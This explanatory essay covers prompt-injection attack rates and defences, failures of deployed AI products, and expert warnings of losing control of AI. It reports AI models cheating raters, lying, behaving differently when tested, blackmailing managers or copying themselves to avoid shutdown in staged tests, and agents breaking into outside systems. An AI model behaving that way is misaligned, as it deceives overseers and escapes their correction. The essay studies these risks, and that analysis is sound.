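Developers now publish attack success rates in system cards, the documents that describe their tests of a new model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05% of attacks typed in by a user succeeded, compared with 3.77% of attacks hidden in material the agent reads. The hidden attacks, which are the kind that matters for agents, succeeded about 75 times as often. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of hidden attacks, so roughly 3% still succeeded.

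Anthropic reported lower figures for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. It used a set of attacks that the security firm Gray Swan built with the UK and US governments' AI institutes and several developers. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against the previous model, Opus 4.8, and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran this comparison itself and its own model did best, but Opus 5 also improved on the earlier model by a large margin in Anthropic's other tests.

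### What happens when attackers try again

A low success rate per attempt is less comforting than it looks, because attackers can repeat themselves cheaply. If 1% of attempts succeed and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

This is why Willison calls a filter that stops 95% of attacks a failure. Against such a filter, 14 independent attempts give an attacker a better than even chance of getting through at least once.

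Real attempts are not independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for one and for 100 attempts on an earlier Gray Swan test, and VentureBeat does the same for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operates a computer through the screen. The table shows how far the measured rates differ from those expected if attempts were independent. Its rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models.

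| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan test | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
| Opus 5, operating a computer | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

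The measured rates are lower in every row because the failures cluster. In the last row, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where attacks worked about 7.5% of the time. Repeated attempts therefore help an attacker less than the simple formula suggests, unless he has found a vulnerable scenario, in which case they help him more. He also doesn't have to attack one person 100 times, because, as Anthropic points out, a single malicious web page can reach every agent that reads it.

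Anthropic argues that its tests are harsher than real life, where attackers risk detection with every attempt and usually can't practise on the exact system they are targeting. That is plausible, although attackers have plenty of time to study a popular product. Anthropic had also not yet opened Opus 5 to its usual public contest, in which people earn rewards for breaking the model.

In tests of agents that use a browser, 3.70% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded without safeguards. With "auto mode" on, none succeeded across 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. Auto mode adds one program that scans incoming material for hidden instructions and another that blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw* presented the result as a possible solution, but one that depends on auto mode. The two programs seem to provide most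 of the protection, since they also cut the success rate of attacks on Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, from 29.7% to zero.

Auto mode's zero failures in 129 scenarios are strong evidence of progress, but they do not rule out rare failures. If auto mode failed in 2% of such scenarios, a test of this size would still find no failures about 7% of the time. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) acknowledged that developers are "getting much better at blocking" prompt injection "in specific cases" but maintained that preventing it in general is impossible.

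### Limiting the damage

If some attacks will always get through, developers can try to limit what a hijacked agent can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends running agents in isolated environments, giving them only the access they need and monitoring them for unusual behaviour. David C relays a stricter rule from a discussion between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista: while a model processes somebody's text, it should have only that person's privileges. These limits can also contain agents that break into outside systems without an attacker's prompting, as some did in 2026.

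Under the stricter rule, an email assistant that opens a stranger's message can summarise it but can't search old mail, forward anything or delete anything. Ordinary software enforces the limit, so it holds even if the message completely fools the model. But the assistant can no longer do much of what people want from it. For example, a user who asks it to find and pay the plumber's invoice is asking it to act on something a near-stranger wrote.

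Asking the user to approve each important action restores some of that usefulness. OpenAI's agent asks before it buys something or sends an email, and the company advises users to check these requests carefully and to avoid broad instructions such as dealing with all their email. This works well for a payment to a plumber, because the user can check the name and amount in a few seconds. It works less well when an agent takes hundreds of small steps, since few people will read the two-hundredth request as closely as the first. Willison notes that Anthropic's coding agent now defaults to auto mode on most paid plans, so software does more of this checking. That saves the user time, but unlike a fixed limit on permissions, it relies on the software's judgement, which can be wrong.

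Filters can also make agents less useful. In the Waterloo researchers' tests, a filter called PromptGuard threw out every document it flagged, including the information the agent needed. Under one attack, it blocked slightly more injections than the researchers' own method, but the agent finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks. The researchers' method trained the agent to check before each action whether the action served the user's request. Without an attack, that agent completed 64.95% of its tasks, compared with 61.86% before the training. Persistent attackers still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks the researchers had chosen because they had known weaknesses.

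Security therefore doesn't always make an agent less useful, at least for small models on test tasks. The trade-off is hardest to avoid where an agent must read text from strangers, see private data and act without anyone checking. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

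## The warning that products are sold on untested claims

Anyone deciding whether a job can tolerate an AI system's mistakes needs to know how often the system makes them. Its sellers usually know best, and they rarely have to disclose it. Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, think that most debate about AI skips this problem. They argue that people should ask whether a system works as advertised before asking whether it is fair or aligned.

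### The assumption that it works

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) opens with people harmed by systems they had not chosen. Michigan's software for detecting benefit fraud falsely flagged over 20,000 cases. One of the accused, Brian Russell, went bankrupt, and the state took two years to clear him. A tenant-screening tool gave Davone Jackson a false arrest record, and he spent nearly a year in a motel room with his nine-year-old daughter.

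A product that doesn't work has few benefits to weigh against its harms. Raji and colleagues complain that even critics forget to check whether products work. Auditors of hiring software, for example, rarely test whether it can pick good employees. They mostly test whether it selects enough people from protected groups, and a program that picked applicants at random would usually pass.

The paper borrows the word "criti-hype" for criticism that takes sellers' claims at face value. Timnit Gebru objected to the 2023 pause letter on similar grounds, and Raji and colleagues cite *Stochastic Parrots*, her paper with Emily Bender. In June 2022, before ChatGPT, they also called the fear of losing control of AI "extremely premature". That claim has held up less well than the rest of their argument, given that some agents broke into outside systems in 2026.

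To find out how products fail, they took a database of more than 800 incidents and kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed. They sorted these into four types.

| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | No data could support the prediction | Software that claims to detect criminality in a face |
| Engineering failure | Developers design, build or test the system badly | Idaho's formula for disability support, whose makers had to throw out two-thirds of their records |
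| Failure after deployment | Real use differs from what the developers planned for | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photos in almost half of one year's facial-recognition searches |
| Communication failure | The seller misstates what the product does | ScaleFactor's "AI" bookkeeping, which accountants mostly did by hand |

The database of failures shows that a seller can mislead customers without inventing anything. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's face-recognition service, at its default setting, to compare members of Congress with police mugshots. The service wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon replied that police should demand 95% or 99% confidence before accepting a match, but Amazon's marketing had used 80% or 85%, and the advice to go higher was in manuals that users didn't read. A database of failures can't show how common failure is, so it doesn't establish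 the paper's opening claim that deployed systems "often do not work".

Makers of aircraft and other safety-critical products already have to prove safety before use, and the 25 scientists in *Science* wanted the same rule for AI. Raji and colleagues want AI developers to learn from the standards for aircraft and car software, and from an aerospace procedure called "failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis", in which engineers list the ways each part could fail, what would happen next, and how anyone would notice.

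A smoke alarm that Nest Labs recalled in 2014 shows why it helps to write down possible failures and their effects. Owners could silence the alarm with a wave of the hand, but the company discovered that they could also do so by accident. No sensor recognises a wave perfectly. An engineer who had written down "sensor mistakes another movement for a wave" and then "alarm stays silent during a fire" would have asked for a backup, which the alarm lacked.

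Such a list is harder to make for a chatbot, because nobody knows everything people will use it for. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which reprints Raji and colleagues' four types, warns that some faults appear only in real use, so even informative tests before release may miss them. Raji and colleagues accept that no amount of testing guarantees faultless software. They are concerned with products that fail at their basic job, and they think existing law could deal with many of these. The US Federal Trade Commission can already act against misleading claims without proving that the seller meant to deceive. Product-liability law had been less useful, since as of 2022 it had never produced a verdict over defective software.

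### Birhane's keynote

Birhane made this argument at the AI for Good summit in Geneva on 8 July 2025. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025), she said that companies worth billions had sold "fully autonomous" products that turned out to depend on human workers. She gave the example of Builder.ai, a recently collapsed company that she said had used thousands of engineers in India.

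She also described an audit of language models, including GPT-4, that gave them the same sentence in standard English and in another dialect. The models associated the first version with words such as "intelligent" and the second with "lazy" and "dirty". She blamed the data at every stage, arguing that training data favour Western values, that filters remove minorities' vocabulary more often than other words, and that a few elite institutions supply most of the tests. She said that using such systems to solve complex political problems was therefore like "building with rotting wood and expecting a palace".

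This goes further than Raji and colleagues, who mostly want sellers to prove their claims. In *AI For Good*, slides for an earlier talk at the United Nations, Birhane (2024) argued that the more socially complex a problem is, the less machine learning can capture it. She also quoted Weizenbaum's 1985 complaint that flooding schools with computers was more comfortable than confronting "ugly social realities".

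The keynote slides in *AI for Social Good* (Birhane, 2025) list evidence that AI often fails to live up to the claims made about it, including a test of legal research tools and an Australian trial of machine-written summaries. Birhane used a welfare algorithm in Amsterdam to show that careful design may not be enough. The three cases support her argument to different degrees.

### "Hallucination-free" legal research

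In 2023 and 2024, the two companies that dominate American legal research sold AI tools with strong claims about their reliability. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content.

Both used retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a legal database for relevant documents and adds them to the user's question, and a language model writes an answer from the combined text. The search can still return the wrong documents, and the model can misinterpret the right ones.

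Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested the promises with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they couldn't select the ones that the tools got wrong. Some came from practice bar exams. Others concerned overturned cases, differences between courts, or simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a deliberate mistake about the law. The researchers counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted a response as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source for its main claims.

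| Tool | Tested in 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | March–April | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | May | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | March–April | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI looks about as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it rarely gave a complete answer. It hallucinated in nearly half of its complete answers, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

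LexisNexis's promise was true in a narrow sense, since a tool could keep it by linking to the same famous case every time. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case decided by another judge. Westlaw's tool wrongly described Nebraska's supreme court as reversing the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do. These errors may be more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to read the source to catch them.

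The tools still hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database. That comparison probably overstates their advantage, since the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which may have made it guess more often. The evidence against the vendors' own promises is stronger. It was hard to get because Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool and granted it only after the first results came out.

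One objection is that the tested products are old. LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) later put 200 American legal research questions to ChatGPT, to three specialist products from other companies (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), and to a group of lawyers working without AI. The four products scored within four points of one another and did better than the lawyers, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Alexi's own press release on Business Wire puts its accuracy at 80%, against 71% for the lawyers.

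Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears in those results. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. The vendor may have had good reasons, but its customers can't judge them. Although the October 2025 test weakens the claim that legal AI doesn't work, it supports the concern that sellers don't have to show that their products work.

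General chatbots haven't improved steadily at citing cases either. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models that found no consistent fall in the rate of hallucinated citations. GPT-5.1, since superseded, invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. The paper also cites a public list of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The count is not an error rate, because the increase could come from more lawyers using AI or more judges checking. Specialist tools have the problem too. In October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted copying claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

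### The Australian summaries

Birhane's second example is much weaker. In January and February 2024, Amazon Web Services ran a trial for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's financial regulator. Amazon compared several models, chose Meta's Llama2-70B and had the model summarise five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry, according to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*.

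Five ASIC employees graded these summaries alongside ones by people, without knowing that a machine had written any of them. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024) reported that the human summaries scored 61 points out of 75 and the model's scored 35. The assessors complained that the model missed key points, included false information and was "wordy and pointless". They thought using it could create more work, because someone would have to check everything.

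The test was small, with only five documents, and the testers had spent just a week adjusting the model and its instructions. Three of the five assessors said afterwards that they had suspected AI was involved, so the grading may not have been entirely blind. Better models came out during the trial, and ASIC expected later ones to improve. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well AI summarises in 2026, or even of how well the best models did when Birhane spoke.

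ASIC tested the tool, never used it in its regulatory work and shelved it straight after the trial, so this also isn't a case of a customer relying on an untested claim. Birhane (2026), in *AI for Good*, complains that governments make policy and adopt AI based on "potentials and promises", and urges them to demand evidence of the benefits first, as ASIC did.

### Amsterdam's welfare algorithm

Over six years, Dutch authorities using an algorithm wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child-benefit fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to do better with Smart Check, a program to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants and visit them at home, though a flag didn't mean rejection.

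The program gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, consulted outside experts and showed journalists the code. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, then analysed the results. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse used totals that the city calculated.

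Amsterdam wanted the share of applicants whom the program wrongly flagged to be the same in every group. This share depends on two other numbers:

$$\text{share wrongly flagged} = \text{share flagged} \times \text{share of flags that are wrong}$$

For the first version of the model, the figures were:

| Applicants | Flagged | Flags that were wrong | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 34.58% | 39.60% | 13.70% |
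| Non-Dutch | 53.04% | 33.33% | 17.68% |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the city's measure, but unfair to Dutch applicants by the measure in the middle column, since flags against them were more often mistaken. If the groups really differ in how many applications deserve investigation, reducing one gap tends to widen another, so somebody has to choose which kind of unfairness matters more.

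The city chose its measure and gave some past cases more weight in training until the gap almost disappeared. In the summer of 2023 it tried the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications. The program flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that deserved to be flagged. The bias had also reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. Amsterdam stopped the pilot that November, after spending about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consulting by Deloitte.

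Birhane told her audience that the city "did everything right" but that the algorithm could not tackle "inherently social issues". Lighthouse Reports traced part of the failure to a more ordinary problem with the training data. More than half of the cases in it had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The program therefore greatly overestimated how many applications were suspicious, which the city could easily have corrected by raising the score needed for a flag. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Smart Check shows that a developer can follow all the usual advice and still produce a system that doesn't work, but one failed pilot doesn't prove that every such system would fail.

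One could call the pilot a success, because the city found the problem and stopped before the program had judged everyone. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, replied that the money could have paid for staff to talk to people in need. It also reports that in March 2022 a council of benefit recipients and advocates had asked the city to drop the project, which they thought disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

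Pilots protect people only if someone runs them and acts on the results. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare algorithm singled out vulnerable groups. New York's transport authority went ahead with facial recognition after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%, according to Raji and colleagues.

Defenders of Smart Check have a better argument when they compare it with the caseworkers it was meant to replace. The city found that the caseworkers also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than others, and more than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing. Amsterdam has gone back to using caseworkers. "Why do we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents?" asked Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council that opposed the project, answered that the council had always called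 the human process discriminatory too.

A mistake can also be harder to correct when software makes it than when a person does. An applicant can argue with a caseworker, but in Idaho, the officials who heard appeals against the disability formula said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question its results. This is a reason to give people a proper appeal, but not necessarily to keep software out of welfare offices.

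Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, objected to the purpose of the program. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied. That program would make mistakes too, but a wrongly flagged person might get an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

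## The warning that AI systems may escape human control

While Raji and colleagues want sellers to prove that their products work, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote the field's leading textbook, wants developers to prove that people can stay in control of their systems. He, Hinton and Bengio warn of a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. So do Paul Christiano, who co-invented a key training method behind ChatGPT and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, and Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026 after Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon. Their argument combines several claims about how developers build and use AI today with a forecast of where this leads.

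### From training to loss of control

Developers shape a chatbot's behaviour through training instead of writing its goals into code. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped invent, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they liked. In a talk in Munich in January 2026, Russell compared this to saying "good dog" or "bad dog", according to Koch's column *Germansplaining*. The ratings only approximate what the developer wants, so a model can score well by impressing the raters without doing the job.

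*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) contains three lectures that Christiano gave in Toronto in November 2026. He argues that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalties for cheating don't reliably help, because a grader can only penalise the cheating it detects. A model can avoid the penalty by working honestly or by cheating more cleverly, and training can reinforce either.

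A model pursues an outcome, in the sense meant here, if its actions keep steering towards that outcome even when something gets in the way, whether or not it has desires.

Russell often uses the story of King Midas, who starved after wishing for everything he touched to turn to gold. Similarly, a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible might give everyone tumours so that it could run more trials at once. This example is less persuasive now that chatbots can explain why nobody would want that. But a model that can describe what people want won't necessarily act on it, and Christiano's cheating models illustrate this problem better.

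Developers also can't check a model's goals by looking inside it. Turner told an audience in New Delhi that people assume AI developers understand their systems as engineers understand bridges, according to NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*. An engineer can calculate from the drawings how much weight a bridge will carry, but a language model consists of billions of numbers that training has adjusted, and nobody can reliably predict from them what the model will do in a new situation. Russell says that the companies "haven't the faintest idea how these systems actually work". That is an exaggeration, since the companies know how they train and run the models, but it is fair about the models' goals.

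That leaves testing, but Turner worries that models may behave differently when they can tell that someone is watching. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If a dangerous model can't recognise tests and misbehaves in 80% of them, passing one test cuts that chance to about 2%. If it recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, but still misbehaves in 80% of the rest, passing one test only cuts the chance to about 9%.

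The same problem makes alarming results harder to interpret. Russell told the Munich audience about tests in which models blackmailed managers or tried to copy themselves to avoid being switched off. Testers designed these scenarios to give the model a reason to misbehave. A model that recognises a staged scenario might be doing what the scenario suggests, so the results show that the behaviour is possible but not how common it would be in ordinary use.

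Developers are giving AI systems more work with less supervision. Turner compares agents to gig workers, who take a task and work on it independently. He said a researcher at a leading laboratory had told him that people there no longer checked AI-generated work themselves and were building another AI system to monitor the first. This is a second-hand account of one laboratory, but Christiano expects the practice to spread. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he predicted that people would soon find large parts of AI development "extremely hard" to follow and would have to rely on AI to review AI. An AI reviewer may well have the same faults as the system it checks if their training was similar.

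Russell and Bengio want developers to build AI differently. Russell's ideal machine has no objectives of its own and pursues only human interests, while remaining unsure what those are. This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off, because it might be wrong about what they want. Bengio proposes a "Scientist AI", which developers would train to model what is true rather than to produce answers that people rate highly. Christiano's research organisation, the Alignment Research Center, is working on another alternative, but he puts its chance of success closer to 10% than 50%.

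### Today's systems and the forecast

These researchers claim much less about today's systems than the headlines suggest. Christiano told reporters in October 2026 that incidents such as the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face had caused "very small-scale harms". He worries about an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth. In that scenario, anyone who tried to stop them, including the US president, would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military.

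In Toronto he called the risk of a takeover within three years "high". He thought most of that risk was further off, but saw "meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months". The next evening he gave the period as six to 18 months, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

His forecast is so near because he expects AI to speed up AI research. Companies want AI to do the work of their own researchers, and if it can, each improvement could bring the next one sooner, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports his evidence. On a Center for AI Safety test of freelance jobs that take about ten hours, AI systems did under 2% of the jobs acceptably a year earlier and now do about 40%. He also said AI had made more progress in mathematics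 in October than in the previous decade. Two months earlier he put the chance of a sustained acceleration at one-half, and he now puts it at about two-thirds, but he says he has little confidence in these numbers.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can check every detail of a formal proof. Christiano conceded that AI research is "messier" and that a shortage of computing power holds it back more. He also complained that companies keep the most relevant data private. He said that three researchers from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, spent weeks going through Anthropic's private data and reached a similar conclusion to his, but couldn't publish the results. The public therefore can't check that part of his case.

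Even a very capable system won't take over unless its goals lead it to try. Christiano told the reporters that within six to 18 months, humanity might struggle to prevail against AI systems "if they wanted to escape human control". His evidence that they might want to is mostly that models cheat to get high scores. Cheating on a test is very different from a lasting effort to overpower people, and this part of the argument has the least evidence. Christiano himself called a conflict between people and their own programs "a very peculiar thing to happen".

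Russell is less careful about separating the present from the future. According to The Straits Times' *AI triggering ‘flashing warning signals’, researcher says*, he spoke of "flashing warning signals" at a conference in Paris in February 2026. These included agents that escaped or plotted to escape human control, chatbots that encouraged people to harm themselves, and unprompted emails he had received from AI systems claiming to be sentient. The escaping agents are relevant to a loss of control, but the harmful chatbots are a serious problem of a different kind. The emails are very weak evidence of anything, since a language model can produce a claim of sentience as easily as any other sentence.

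### Warnings from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter of the signatories were anonymous. By 2 August, the total was 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

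The letter asks for less than its title might suggest. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories want the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary. Someone could sign it while thinking a loss of control very unlikely. Company leaders also signed, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

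Jacob Coxon went much further when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on the first stage of training. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, he wrote, but they believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces much of what he wrote.

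According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, not fake. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies to slow down, but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. But he also wrote that "the risk from present models is low". Coxon similarly told CNN that "Right now there's no risk of extinction", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could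 Kill Us*, but he told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

In a formal assessment from August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from AI that automates research as low. But the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before and saw "early signs of potential acceleration", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*.

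Coxon and Hubinger are well placed to report what people in these companies believe and whether a plan exists. They have less of an advantage in predicting what a future system will do, because nobody has seen one. Such warnings may also serve the companies' interests.

### Comparing the probabilities

Newspapers often print the experts' probabilities side by side as if they answered the same question. For example, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Hinton's estimate with Amodei's, though Hinton's was for extinction and Amodei's was for things going "really, really badly". Reports of a single talk can also differ. NDTV wrote that Turner gave a one-in-three chance of AI killing humanity within ten years, while NDTV Profit (2026) reported the same chance for either extinction or "a catastrophic derailment of civilisation", a broader category.

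| Who | Probability | Of what | By when | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | Not reported | Not reported |
| Amodei | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | Not reported | Not reported |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI killing all humans | Within a decade | Personal opinion |
| Turner | One in three | Extinction or a derailed civilisation | Within ten years | Intuition from working on AI safety |
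| Christiano, September 2026 | 4% and 15% | Catastrophic loss of control | Within one year and three years | Personal judgement |
| Christiano, November 2026 | About 50% | AI takeover | None given | Personal judgement, if developers build AI as fast as they can |

Averaging these numbers makes no sense. Christiano thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die in a takeover, but he counts a takeover as a disaster even if everyone survives. His 50-50 estimate also depends on a condition he doesn't expect to hold. He hopes the real probability is "much lower", because developers won't take the fastest route. Even so, he told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them.

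His September estimates are at least consistent with each other. A constant risk of 4% a year would reach $1 - 0.96^3 \approx 11.5\%$ after three years. His three-year estimate was 15%, which fits his view that most of the danger lies beyond the next year.

But consistent estimates can still be inaccurate, and nobody can check forecasts of human extinction against outcomes the way weather forecasters check theirs. Christiano said that there was no quantitative model and no set of similar past events, so any number expresses "someone's subjective opinion". Turner said that his own figure was intuitive and did not come from a formal model. Axios explains that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory. People outside it hear something closer to an airline's safety chief announcing a one-in-ten chance of a crash.

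Bengio says that "even a 1% chance of something going really, really bad is not acceptable" to him, in 80,000 Hours' *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026). That is a sensible attitude to a 1% risk of catastrophe, and it means he doesn't have to choose between Hinton's estimate and Turner's. But he still needs a reason to think the risk is nearer 1% than one in a million, and that reason has to come from the argument about training and testing. Sarah Erfani, a University of Melbourne professor who appeared on a panel with Russell, takes the risks seriously but doesn't expect "doom and gloom in the next five years".

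### Russell's comparison with nuclear power

Russell compared the risk of extinction from AI with the risk of failure allowed at nuclear plants at an event held alongside the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 18 February 2026 (Mint, 2026). He said European plants have to keep the risk of failure below one in 10 million a year, while some AI companies publicly put the risk of extinction at 10–20% and engineers had told him 60% or 70%. "So we're off by a factor of 10 to 50 million," he said.

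The reported numbers don't produce that factor. A 10% risk is 1 million times the nuclear limit, and a 50% risk is 5 million times the limit:

$$\frac{0.1}{1/10{,}000{,}000} = 1{,}000{,}000 \qquad \frac{0.5}{1/10{,}000{,}000} = 5{,}000{,}000$$

Even certain extinction would exceed the limit by a factor of only 10 million.

Russell was probably using a stricter limit for extinction than for a meltdown, which would be reasonable. In Munich a month earlier, he had suggested a limit of one in 100 million for extinction and said that AI was off by a factor of 10 million. Risks of 10% to 50% are exactly 10 million to 50 million times that limit. It is unclear from Mint's article whether Russell or the reporter left out this step, so it would be unfair to blame him.

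He hasn't always used the same factor. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), an interview from that December, he put the acceptable risk of extinction between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He then called AI systems "100,000 to a million times too dangerous". A 10% risk would be 10 million times the looser limit.

The comparison also mixes units. The nuclear limit is for one year, while estimates like Hubinger's and Turner's cover about a decade. If a total risk $P$ is spread evenly over ten years, the yearly risk is $1 - (1-P)^{1/10}$, which makes the factors much smaller:

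| Risk over ten years | Risk per year | Compared with one in 10 million | Compared with one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05% | About 105,000 times | About 1 million times |
| 50% | 6.7% | About 670,000 times | About 6.7 million times |

Even after these corrections, the risk from the AI companies would exceed both limits. If the risk over the decade were only 0.1%, the yearly risk would be about 1,000 times the limit for a meltdown and 10,000 times the stricter one.

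A more serious weakness is that the AI figures are opinions, while nuclear engineers can estimate the risk of a meltdown from how often pumps, valves and backup generators fail. Dividing an opinion by an engineering standard only gives another opinion, so the comparison can't show how dangerous AI is.

The warning works better as an argument about who has the burden of proof. A nuclear operator must show that a plant is safe before switching it on, even if critics can't prove that it will melt down. Russell wants AI developers to show, before release, that the risk of losing control is below a set limit. No accepted method exists for showing this, so a strict rule would effectively ban the most powerful systems until somebody found one. People who think Russell's fears are far-fetched will find such a ban absurd.

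### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Some critics object to these warnings, even if they might be true, because they think talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors argued this in 2023. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, one respondent wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not evil AI.

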